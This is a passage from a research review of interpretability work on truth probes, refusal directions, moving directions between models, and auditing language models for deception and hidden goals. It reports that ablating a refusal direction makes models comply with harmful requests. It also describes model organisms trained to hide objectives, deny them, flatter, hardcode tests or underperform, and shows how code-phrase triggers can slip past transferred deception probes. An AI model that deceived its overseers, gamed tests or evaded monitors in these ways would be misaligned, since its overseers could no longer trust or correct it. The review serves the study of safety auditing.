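The fictional and ethical statements that Ying and colleagues used are more revealing. They labelled "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, along with "I told the jury the correct information", which describes behaviour most people consider ethical. Probes transferred well between these statements and factual claims such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". A direction that works for all three kinds of statement is very unlikely to measure facts about the physical world. It may track agreement with the relevant texts, or a broader kind of acceptability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues warn that this could have introduced misleading cues. Comparing their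 probes with a wording classifier like Garg's would show how much those cues matter.

They also tested prompts that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted a true statement as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would score close to 0, and one that tracked dishonesty in this sense would score close to 1. Probes trained on the ordinary types of truth scored near 0.5, which fits neither. The instruction to pretend apparently changed the activations enough that the probes stopped being informative.

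A better test would use statements where the training text contradicts the facts. Researchers could train a small model on text that consistently asserts a false claim, then apply a probe trained only on uncontroversial facts. On the distribution view, the probe should label the false claim true. Testing common myths would take less work, but the results would be harder to interpret because the web contains both the myths and many pages debunking them.

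### Where the refusal direction comes from

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Removing the direction from the model's activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

For the final layer, part of this follows from the output formula. Refusals tend to begin with a few words such as "I can't", while other answers may begin with "Sure". Every next-token predictor has a linear readout of that choice, whatever text it learned from, so no appended question is needed. The surprising part is that a single direction in the hidden layers affects the model's behaviour so strongly.

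*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example of what different kinds of evidence can establish. A researcher may find that a representation predicts refusal, or that changing it changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. Neither result establishes that the representation is the only mechanism of refusal, or that changing it will have the same effect on new kinds of request.

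*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* extracted a refusal direction from chat models and measured how strongly the activations of the corresponding base models aligned with it. The alignment was similar in base and chat models, from which the paper infers that the direction already exists after pretraining and that safety training connects it to refusal. Since base models don't refuse harmful requests by default, the direction presumably has a different role in them, such as distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

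*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tried the opposite comparison, using directions from base models to intervene in the corresponding chat models. The scores in the table measure how often the model refused.

| Chat model and intervention | No intervention | Chat model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, direction added on harmless requests | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
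| Gemma-2-9B, direction added on harmless requests | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, direction removed on harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B, direction removed on harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The paper calls the base directions unsuccessful in both models. That is accurate for Gemma, but in Qwen the base direction removed most of the refusals. Qwen is a very small model and may simply be easy to disrupt, which a comparison with random directions would test.

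The two papers' results are compatible. If the base direction is at 60 degrees to the chat direction, activations that vary along one will also vary along the other, so the chat direction will seem to be present in the base model. But removing the base direction from a vector along the chat direction would leave three-quarters of its component in the chat direction. Pretraining may supply a direction that roughly separates harmful from harmless requests. Post-training may then sharpen this direction, rotate it and connect it to the model's response.

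Measuring how much post-training data contributes requires varying it while holding the base model fixed, or applying the same data to different base models. Researchers can do neither with released chat models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that the developers of these models don't disclose their safety data, which makes differences in refusal hard to trace to a cause. The differences can be large. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in the paper's benchmark. The main analysis therefore uses base models trained for the study.

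That Mistral model is also one of the six in which Bürger and colleagues found the two truth directions. So a model can share its truth structure with others and still differ greatly from them in how often it refuses. We would expect this if truth directions came mostly from pretraining and refusal mostly from post-training, although the benchmark measured the model's behaviour, not its refusal direction.

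*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals that occur because a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Released models learn the two kinds of refusal from different data at different stages, so a difference in their representations might reflect only the training history. To control for this, the paper trains models from three families on both kinds under one protocol.

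The models refused harmful requests reliably with either order of training, but when safety training came first, they lost general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. Putting safety training second avoided these losses.

### Refusal across languages

Changing the language of the requests tests whether a refusal direction depends on the analyst's choice of English prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) derived directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests in three models. Removing any of these directions raised compliance with harmful requests to about 90% or higher in the other languages where the models normally refuse them. In Yoruba, which safety training covers less well, Gemma-2-9B's compliance rose from about 58% to over 90%.

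So the direction is not tied to English words. But "universal" here means across languages within one network. The same result in three models shows that each has a direction that works across languages, but it does not show that a vector from one model would work in another.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found a limit to this by deriving directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction worked about as well as the English one, raising compliance to between 90% and 97% in every language tested. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no measurable effect in any language, including their own, after accounting for languages where compliance was already too high to rise much further.

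If a model rarely refuses in Tajik, comparing its activations on harmful and harmless Tajik requests may reveal a difference in topic but not in refusal. That would support the idea that the refusal direction depends on post-training and the languages that training covers. Another possible explanation is that the model understands Tajik too poorly to recognise a harmful request. This would be less likely if a probe trained and tested on Tajik requests could detect harmfulness.

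### What each comparison held fixed

None of these experiments retrained a model on the same text from a new random start, which would be the most direct test of the network view. Comparisons between model families change the weights, the text and the tokenization together, while comparisons between base and chat models keep most of the weights. The evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out extreme versions of the views than for choosing among moderate ones.

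| Comparison | What stayed fixed | Result | Which view it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two truth directions in six models (Bürger and colleagues) | Statements and method; weights in one pair | The pattern recurs at different layers | Counts against the network view; cannot separate shared text from shared architecture |
| Number comparisons in two sizes of LLaMA-2 (Marks and Tegmark) | Statements, model family and probably text | Opposite directions in one model, a common direction in the other | Counts against the strongest distribution view |
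| Probes against a wording classifier (Garg) | Training and test statements | Probes transfer from numbers to Spanish; wording does not | Counts against the simplest analyst view |
| Plain and negated statements at each layer (Poulis and colleagues) | Network | Labels reverse in early layers and are correct later | Analyst view, for the early layers |
| Statements with and without a question (Poulis and colleagues) | Network and statements | The direction changes greatly for simple facts | Analyst view, for the vector but not for whether truth is readable |
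| Transfer to sycophantic lies in base and chat models (Ying and colleagues) | Inherited weights and types of truth | Transfer is worse in chat models | Distribution view, if it includes post-training data; the network view also allows it |
| Truthful heads in descendants (*The Truth Stays in the Family*) | Inherited weights | The same heads remain useful | Cannot discriminate |
| Chat refusal direction measured in base models (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*) | Inherited weights and the direction | Similar alignment | Cannot discriminate |
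| Base refusal direction used in chat models (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*) | Inherited weights | Little effect in Gemma, a clear effect when removed in Qwen | Suggests a role for post-training; cannot separate its data from the individual network |
| Refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*) | Network | Each direction works in the other languages | Counts against dependence on the analyst's choice of language |
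| Refusal directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*) | Network | Only the Belarusian direction works | Fits an origin in post-training data, but poor understanding of the language could also explain it |

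## Carrying a finding from one model to another

Bürger and colleagues found a general truth direction in six models, but had to estimate it separately in each from labelled statements. The kind of claim determines how much of that work a researcher can skip in the next model.

### Which claims carry over

Suppose a linear probe on the final embeddings of model A can tell English text from Italian. If model B meets the conditions of the equivalence theorems, it has such a probe too, and a researcher can conclude this without comparing the models' vectors. Calculating B's probe from A's requires the matrix that relates the two embedding spaces, but no new labels. The theorems do not guarantee that angles, lengths, or claims about heads and layers, such as "layer 3 resolves ambiguous words", carry over, so a researcher has to check them in B.

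The coordinates of hidden layers, which the theorems don't cover, are just as arbitrary. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix doesn't change what the network computes if the inverse is built into the later blocks. The angles between readout vectors stay the same only if the matrix is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling.

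Joshi and colleagues sort tasks by how closely two descriptions of a network have to match. Classifying inputs into two groups with a linear probe requires the loosest match, because any invertible linear map preserves linear separability. Steering may require each concept's subspace to match as a whole, and editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual components to match. By this standard, the equivalence theorems guarantee a close enough match for probing but not for editing.

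### Two maps for two kinds of vector

Even with the right matrix, it is easy to apply it to the wrong kind of vector. Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be the two models' activations for a text x, and suppose that

h_B(x) = M h_A(x) + b.

Steering vectors and probe vectors then need different maps, as they do for equivalent models. A steering vector v becomes Mv, because it is a difference between two activations and the constant b cancels. A probe vector w becomes M⁻ᵀw, which gives every text its original score plus a fixed constant.

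For example, suppose the first coordinate is ten times as large in B as in A, and the second coordinate is the same. If A's probe and steering vectors are both (1, 1), B's steering vector is (10, 1) and its probe vector is (0.1, 1). The probe and steering vectors are parallel in A but about 79 degrees apart in B. Using (10, 1) as B's probe would give an activation that is (p, q) in A a score of 100p + q instead of the correct p + q, so the second coordinate would have far too little effect on the score.

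When models A and B have different widths, the map M from A to B has no inverse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore fits a separate map N from B back to A and uses Nᵀw as B's probe vector, where w is A's probe vector.

They also tested whether the best probe is the best steering vector within a single model. They compared directions of the form

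(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference of means. A small λ gives a direction that takes more account of the spread within each class, which usually makes it a better classifier. To make the comparison fair, they chose the steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the difference of means than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

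The formula suggests why. Multiplying every activation by M turns Δμ into MΔμ and Σ into MΣMᵀ, so Σ⁻¹Δμ becomes M⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ. The difference of means therefore transforms like a steering vector, while the classifier at λ = 0 transforms like a probe. The two can coincide only in particular coordinates, though this doesn't prove that each must be best at its own task.

### Fitting a map and testing it

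To estimate M, researchers run the same texts through both models and record pairs of activations, one from a chosen layer of each. They use regression to find the matrix M and the constant that best predict B's activations from A's. For two models with 4,096 coordinates each, M has about 17 million entries, so the regression usually includes a penalty on large entries to keep it from fitting noise. The texts need no concept labels. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text and did not use the probes or steering vectors in the fit.

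A map that predicts activations well on the texts used to fit it may fail on others, so it has to be tested on held-out texts. A second useful test is whether the receiving model can use the predicted activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tests this by running the early layers of one model, mapping the result, and letting the other model finish the computation. The table shows the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

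| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched networks do much better than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 10.8, but none beats the smaller model alone. The network that starts in the smaller Gemma and finishes in the larger one has a loss 0.92 higher than the larger model's, so it gives the correct next token about 40% as much probability on average (geometric mean). A linear map evidently captures much of what the layers share, though how much varies between pairs.

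These maps are more reliable than some earlier ones. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) stitched two GPT-2 models together to classify film reviews, and only 3 of 11 random runs clearly beat chance, reaching about 70% accuracy.

### How well directions survive the move

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, from three different developers. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, then subtracted the 0.5 expected by chance. For example, if the target model's own probe scores 0.90 and the carried probe scores 0.84, the carried probe keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%, of the above-chance performance. In their experiments, the carried probes kept between 81% and 91%.

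Steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The percentages kept by steering vectors and probes may also not be comparable, because a probe's direction can change slightly without changing the order of many examples.

Chen and colleagues found that how well a steering vector carries over can depend on the concept. They carried vectors between the two Gemma models to change the language of a response. For some languages the carried vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all. It tended to work better for more common languages, which fits the idea that frequent patterns in the training text lead to more similar representations. Vectors for following formatting instructions carried over less well.

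They found a similar split when they transferred whole sparse autoencoders between models. Latents that responded to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while latents that responded to its meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One latent that reduced the activity of an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also increased the activity of another head there.

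Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, carried directions from smaller to larger models to change how often the larger models propose harmful actions with software tools. They fitted the maps between models on harmless requests. Subtracting the carried direction reduced unsafe proposals by 35.15 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 7.65 points in Ministral-3-14B. When they tried to increase unsafe proposals instead, the carried direction worked better than the larger model's own direction in one pair of models and worse in the other two.

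The chosen layers were at different relative depths in the small and large models. Counting from zero, Bonás and colleagues chose layer 26 of 32 in the small Llama and layer 78 of 80 in the large one, but layer 21 of 34 in the small Ministral and layer 20 of 40 in the large one. They chose each layer by how well a probe at that layer predicted unsafe proposals, so the differences may partly reflect noise. They also needed the larger model's responses to choose the layer and the steering strength, so carrying a direction over still required studying the larger model.

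*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) tries to reduce that need. It extracts a direction from several source models, averages the results in a shared coordinate system, and reconstructs the direction in a new model from that model's activations on a fixed set of inputs. The method requires no examples of the behaviour for the new model.

### When angles survive anyway

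Angles have no guarantee, but Murphy and Brostow found that they often survive quite well. For each word, they took the unembedding vector u and traced it back to an earlier layer. If J is the average matrix of derivatives that describes how the final activation responds to small changes at that layer, then

v = Jᵀu

is the direction there that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of a linear map with no such restriction.

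A rotation preserves angles and lengths, so the two models must arrange these vectors in similar shapes. Identical predictions would not explain this similarity, which suggests that common training methods or architectures push models towards similar geometry. However, the 92% compares the result with another fitted map, not with the receiving model's own vectors. The unrestricted map also requires estimating many more numbers from the same words, so estimation error may explain some of its disadvantage.

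If the map M between two models is close to a rotation, the distinction between probes and steering vectors matters less. For an exact rotation, M⁻ᵀ equals M, so both follow the same rule. Researchers can't assume that the map between a new pair of models is close to a rotation, but they can test it by fitting both kinds of map and comparing them on held-out examples.

### Different sizes and vocabularies

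A linear map from a small model A to a larger model B can reach only part of B's activation space. If A has 2,000 dimensions and B has 4,000, the mapped activations occupy at most 2,000 of B's dimensions. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason their carried sparse autoencoders performed poorly before further training. Starting from the carried autoencoders still cut the computation needed to train a good one on the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%.

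The limit matters most for negative findings. If a probe carried from a small model fails to detect a concept in a large one, the large model may still represent it in dimensions that the map doesn't cover. The researcher would have to train a new probe on the large model before concluding that the concept is absent.

For models with different vocabularies, Marconato and colleagues offer only a conjecture about the shared tokens. In practice, researchers can choose points where the models are comparable. Sadeghi and Becker used the last token of each text, by which point both models have read the same words. Murphy and Brostow used words that form a single token in all five of their model families. They found 13,369 suitable words among the 40,000 most frequent in English.

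The success of their rotations on those words is encouraging for the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the models' predictions differ. Murphy and Brostow also left out very common function words, capitalised words and word fragments, so their result may not apply to the rest of the vocabulary.

### What the evidence supports about a carried direction

When a direction carried from one model works in another, researchers may claim that the two models share a concept or a mechanism. Joshi and colleagues offer a way to check such claims, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. The lowest level, association, is about whether two things occur together. The next, intervention, is about what happens when someone changes one of them. The highest, counterfactual, is about what would have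 happened in a particular case if something had been different.

They recommend stating the exact quantity that would answer the question, then asking which explanations the available evidence cannot distinguish. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported.

The direction that Bonás and colleagues carried from the small Llama to the large one shows how this works.

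| Claim about Llama-3.1-70B | Evidence it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Activations along the carried direction predict unsafe proposals | Scores on new requests, compared with the model's responses | Steering alone does not establish this |
| Subtracting the direction reduces unsafe proposals on requests like those tested | An intervention on held-out requests | Supported, although the size of the effect depends on who judges the responses |
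| Subtracting it would have prevented one particular unsafe proposal | The same case with only the activation changed | An average reduction does not establish this |
| Both models decide through the same internal variable | Evidence about how each model computes its response, and tests that rule out other pathways | Not established |

The choice of judge matters because the responses have no human labels. The reduction ranged from about 12 to 39 percentage points, depending on which language model was the judge. The reduction appeared with every judge, so the claim that the intervention works is better supported than any particular estimate of its size.

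Joshi and colleagues also borrow the idea of transportability, the conditions under which a causal effect found in one setting holds in another. They apply it mainly to new prompts, but carrying a direction between models raises the same question. A researcher has to identify which differences between the models could change the effect, such as post-training data or the layers that use the direction, and test them.

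### Whether the map only matches inputs

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models have learned anything in common. Both models received the same texts, and their activations contain information about those texts, so the map may just translate one encoding of the input into another.

Suppose z is a list of numbers that describes a text, such as which words it contains, and the activations of models A and B are h_A = Pz and h_B = Qz for two matrices P and Q. If h_A preserves everything in z, some matrix P⁺ recovers z from h_A, and M = QP⁺ maps h_A exactly to h_B. If P and Q were random, a probe for any concept that z encodes linearly would still carry over, even though neither model had learned the concept.

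The objection also applies to steering. Let v be the difference between A's mean activations on true and false statements. If the map is exact, Mv equals the difference between B's means on the same statements. The researcher would then have found Mv by studying B directly, and successfully steering B with it shows how B responds to that vector, not whether A uses truth in the same way.

Several controls narrow the range of explanations, but they differ in how well they answer the sceptic.

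| Control | What it can rule out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions (Bonás and colleagues) | Any push of the same size would have the effect | They changed unsafe proposals in the larger models by at most 1.63 points |
| Directions from shuffled behaviour labels (Bonás and colleagues) | Any direction built from real activations would have the effect | In the large Llama, one increased unsafe proposals by 46.5 points, against 27.5 for the carried direction |
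| Shuffled word labels (Murphy and Brostow) | Any two sets of word vectors would look similar | A corrected CKA score fell from 0.78 to 0.002 |
| Unembeddings alone (Murphy and Brostow) | The similarity comes entirely from the vocabulary vectors, not the later layers | The score was 0.64, against 0.78 with the later layers included |

Shuffling the behaviour labels gives a stricter control than using random directions, because the result is still a weighted sum of real activations. It is therefore likely to lie where the activations vary most and the network is sensitive to change. In the large Llama, this control had a larger effect than the carried direction, so the increase in unsafe proposals there is weak evidence that the models share a specific representation of unsafe action.

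Murphy and Brostow's word vectors are better evidence against the sceptic's view than a difference of means, because they depend on what the later layers do with an activation as well as on what the input contained. If a rotation fitted on some words successfully maps other words' vectors from one model to the other, the two models must organise part of their output computation similarly. The score of 0.64 for the unembeddings suggests that much of this similarity is already present in the vocabulary vectors.

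When a direction is computed from labelled texts, the most useful additional test would be to repeat the transfer with an untrained source model. A researcher could give model A random weights, fit a new map from A to B on the same texts, and carry over a direction computed from the same labels. If that direction worked in B as well as the one from the trained model, the transfer would be evidence about the texts and about B, but not about anything A had learned.

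## Auditing a model for deception and hidden goals

An auditor checking a model for deception or hidden goals needs findings about that particular model. If interpretability findings describe the training distribution instead, they should hold for every model that learned the same text well, and it is unclear what looking inside each one would add.

### A dilemma for the auditor

If a model's predictive distribution determines whether it has the property an auditor cares about, then networks with the same distribution either all have the property or all lack it. An auditor who could test the model in enough contexts would never have to look inside it, and interpretability would only save time. If the distribution does not determine the property, two networks could behave identically even though only one has it. An auditor who cleared one would learn nothing about the other, and so would have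 to inspect each network.

What a model does, such as steering paying customers towards a certain supplier, depends only on the probabilities it gives to its next tokens. A goal that affected no output in any context would do no harm while the weights stayed the same, but it could matter after further training. Lee and colleagues trained models to imitate one that had never learned Korean. The trained models made nearly the same predictions, but one of them relearned Korean much faster.

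Lying is a less clear case because it involves belief. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim: the context clearly states the claim, the model states it once researchers remove some pressure to say otherwise, or the model predicts its training text too well for a model that did not believe it. All three depend mainly on contexts and predictions, so distribution-equivalent models would tell the same lies. If lying also required a particular internal cause, predictions alone would not show whether a model was lying.

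### How far querying goes

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible contexts of only 20 tokens, so an auditor has to choose a sample. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of contexts, the chance that n random queries reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one query in a million triggers the behaviour, an auditor who runs 100,000 queries has about a 10% chance of finding it, and would need about 3 million for a 95% chance. A popular model may handle that many conversations very quickly. The auditor's odds are even worse if the behaviour depends on something that users mention but the auditor's sample leaves out.

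Researchers test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. In an early exercise by Samuel Marks and others in 2025, a model had a hidden objective of exploiting known biases in a reward model, the system that scores responses during reinforcement learning. Its developers also trained it not to reveal this objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. The exercise is therefore better evidence for the value of reading training data than of reading activations.

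In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

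| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, from many prompts | 53.2% |
| The model continues replies that someone else began, from many prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used only the model's output and relied on a second language model to write varied prompts. The five interpretability tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

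In one of the behaviours, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the interpretability tools helped. But when the agent used a tool that had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A predictive distribution covers what users will say as well as what the assistant will answer, and in this case it included the behaviour's trigger.

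The comparison may understate what the activations contained, because the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

### Contexts that nobody tried

Looking inside a network doesn't remove the problem of untested contexts, because a network has activations only for the contexts someone runs through it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism that illustrates this. When its system prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denied doing so. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, it behaved like the original model.

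On the enterprise tier, a probe separated false denials from honest ones with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of the honest answers. On the free tier, where the model gave the same denial, the probe scored 0.75 and flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the "persona" active on the free tier may not believe it has a hidden goal. An auditor who examined only free-tier conversations would have cleared the model, even with the probe.

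For the same reason, a direction found in one model cannot show that another model is honest. Suppose auditors have a reliable deception probe for model A and transfer it to model B, using a map fitted on ordinary texts. B behaves like A on all of those texts. But when a prompt contains a certain code phrase, B lies, and its activations move along a coordinate that was zero in every ordinary text. The ordinary texts can't determine the transferred probe's weight on that coordinate, and a regression that penalises large entries will set it to zero. The probe would then miss the lie even if someone happened to use the code phrase. The equivalence theorems don't apply here, because they require A and B to make the same predictions after the code phrase too.

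Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and the difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near them.

### A concept of deception is not deception

Human text contains many lies, in novels, court reports and warnings about fraud. A network that predicts such text well presumably has to keep track of who is lying. The distribution view therefore implies that every capable language model should have some representation of deception, including models that never deceive anyone. Finding a deception direction in a model shows that the model can represent deception, but it is weak evidence that the model deceives anyone.

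*AgentDecept* (2026) ran transcripts of agents based on Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to GLM's activations. The probe for falsification scored 0.979 at picking out the transcripts in which the agent had falsified something, although GLM had only read them. But the probe was less useful than this score suggests, because it caught 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that gave them on 1%.

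A deception probe may therefore be responding to the text a network is processing. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. They removed the reasoning before the answers, which left transcripts with the same structure. Their probe still separated the two sets of activations with a score of 0.995, so the signal must have come from a difference in what the networks had learned.

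That difference may also have been detectable without access to the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. Across eight organisms with hidden goals, the median score was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. The next-token probabilities revealed the lies about as well as the activations did, even though the models answered with denials. For these organisms, the dilemma's first case seems to apply, because the evidence was in the predictions and reading the activations added little on average.

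When a probe doesn't detect a lie, it could mean that the probe is bad or that there was no lie to detect. The probe scored only 0.63 on an organism trained to underperform in mathematics. It scored 0.93 after the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the context, so the model may not have believed it had the goal until then. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs that lie detection depends on. They may only have learned to respond in a certain way.

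### What a deception probe has learned

The most influential deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and others (2025). Their simple design trains a logistic regression on activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using pairs of examples with honest and deceptive instructions. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this design. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that such probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception absent from their training data.

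Other work suggests that a probe's score depends heavily on the examples used to train and test it. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with scores above 0.96 on clean benchmarks failed badly when the style of the text changed, and that training on more varied styles brought the average back to about 0.98. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that matching a probe's training prompts to the type of deception raised its score by 0.108 on average, and from 0.374 to 0.697 on one dataset.

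The number of directions also varies between models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Some of these could reflect features of the arguments the models generated. Even if they all concern deception, removing or monitoring a single direction would leave many others.

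Jayabahu shows how a probe's training examples can make its score misleading. In his game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the required answer always matches the true bit, so a probe trained only on those conversations gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the required answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe that scores s as a detector of truth scores 1 − s as a detector of the required answer.

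In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to deceive every rival, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. An auditor who had only the first result might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to conceal it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the secret bit, it may have decoded a stored copy of the input.

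Jayabahu also found a problem with comparing probes. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of its instructions. Probes fitted separately for each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. The network's weights never changed, so the refitting created most of the apparent variation. Auditors usually have to fit a new probe for each model, and could easily mistake this kind of variation for a difference between the models.

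### Traces of the fine-tuning data

Sometimes activations reveal what a model learned without anyone triggering the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average of

δⱼ = hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before),

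where hⱼ is the activation in the middle layer. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated the average difference into tokens, however, the topic of the fine-tuning often appeared. For a model that had learned to love cats from nothing but sequences of numbers, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it wrote also made its text resemble the fine-tuning data.

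Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested it on 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the activation results and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results identified it for 39%.

This is fairly direct evidence that a finding can describe training data, although the data here come from fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all share a topic, so a network can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of each activation along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better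 at predicting ordinary text.

The trace weakened when the fine-tuning data were more varied. After the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's descriptions averaged more than 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. An auditor therefore can't expect the method to summarise a released model's post-training in the same way.

The gap between 91% and 39% also doesn't show that the activations contained information missing from the predictions, since the agents without activation results saw only generated text. A constant shift in the activations would usually change the next-token probabilities slightly, and averaging those changes over 10,000 texts might reveal the same topic. Minder and colleagues mention a method by Aranguri and McGrath that amplifies the differences between two models' output scores. Testing that method on the same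 organisms would give a better idea of what the activations add.

Much of the contrast with *AuditBench* may come from comparing a model with its earlier version, since the interpretability tools in *AuditBench* examined only the modified model. The *AuditBench* models that learned from demonstrations had also trained on an equal number of ordinary conversations.

### The same habit, harder to find

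If traces depend on the fine-tuning data, a tool's success may depend on how researchers made the organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 organisms based on two models of about 1 billion parameters. Each organism had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when discussing military matters. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted them so that organisms with the same habit showed it about equally often.

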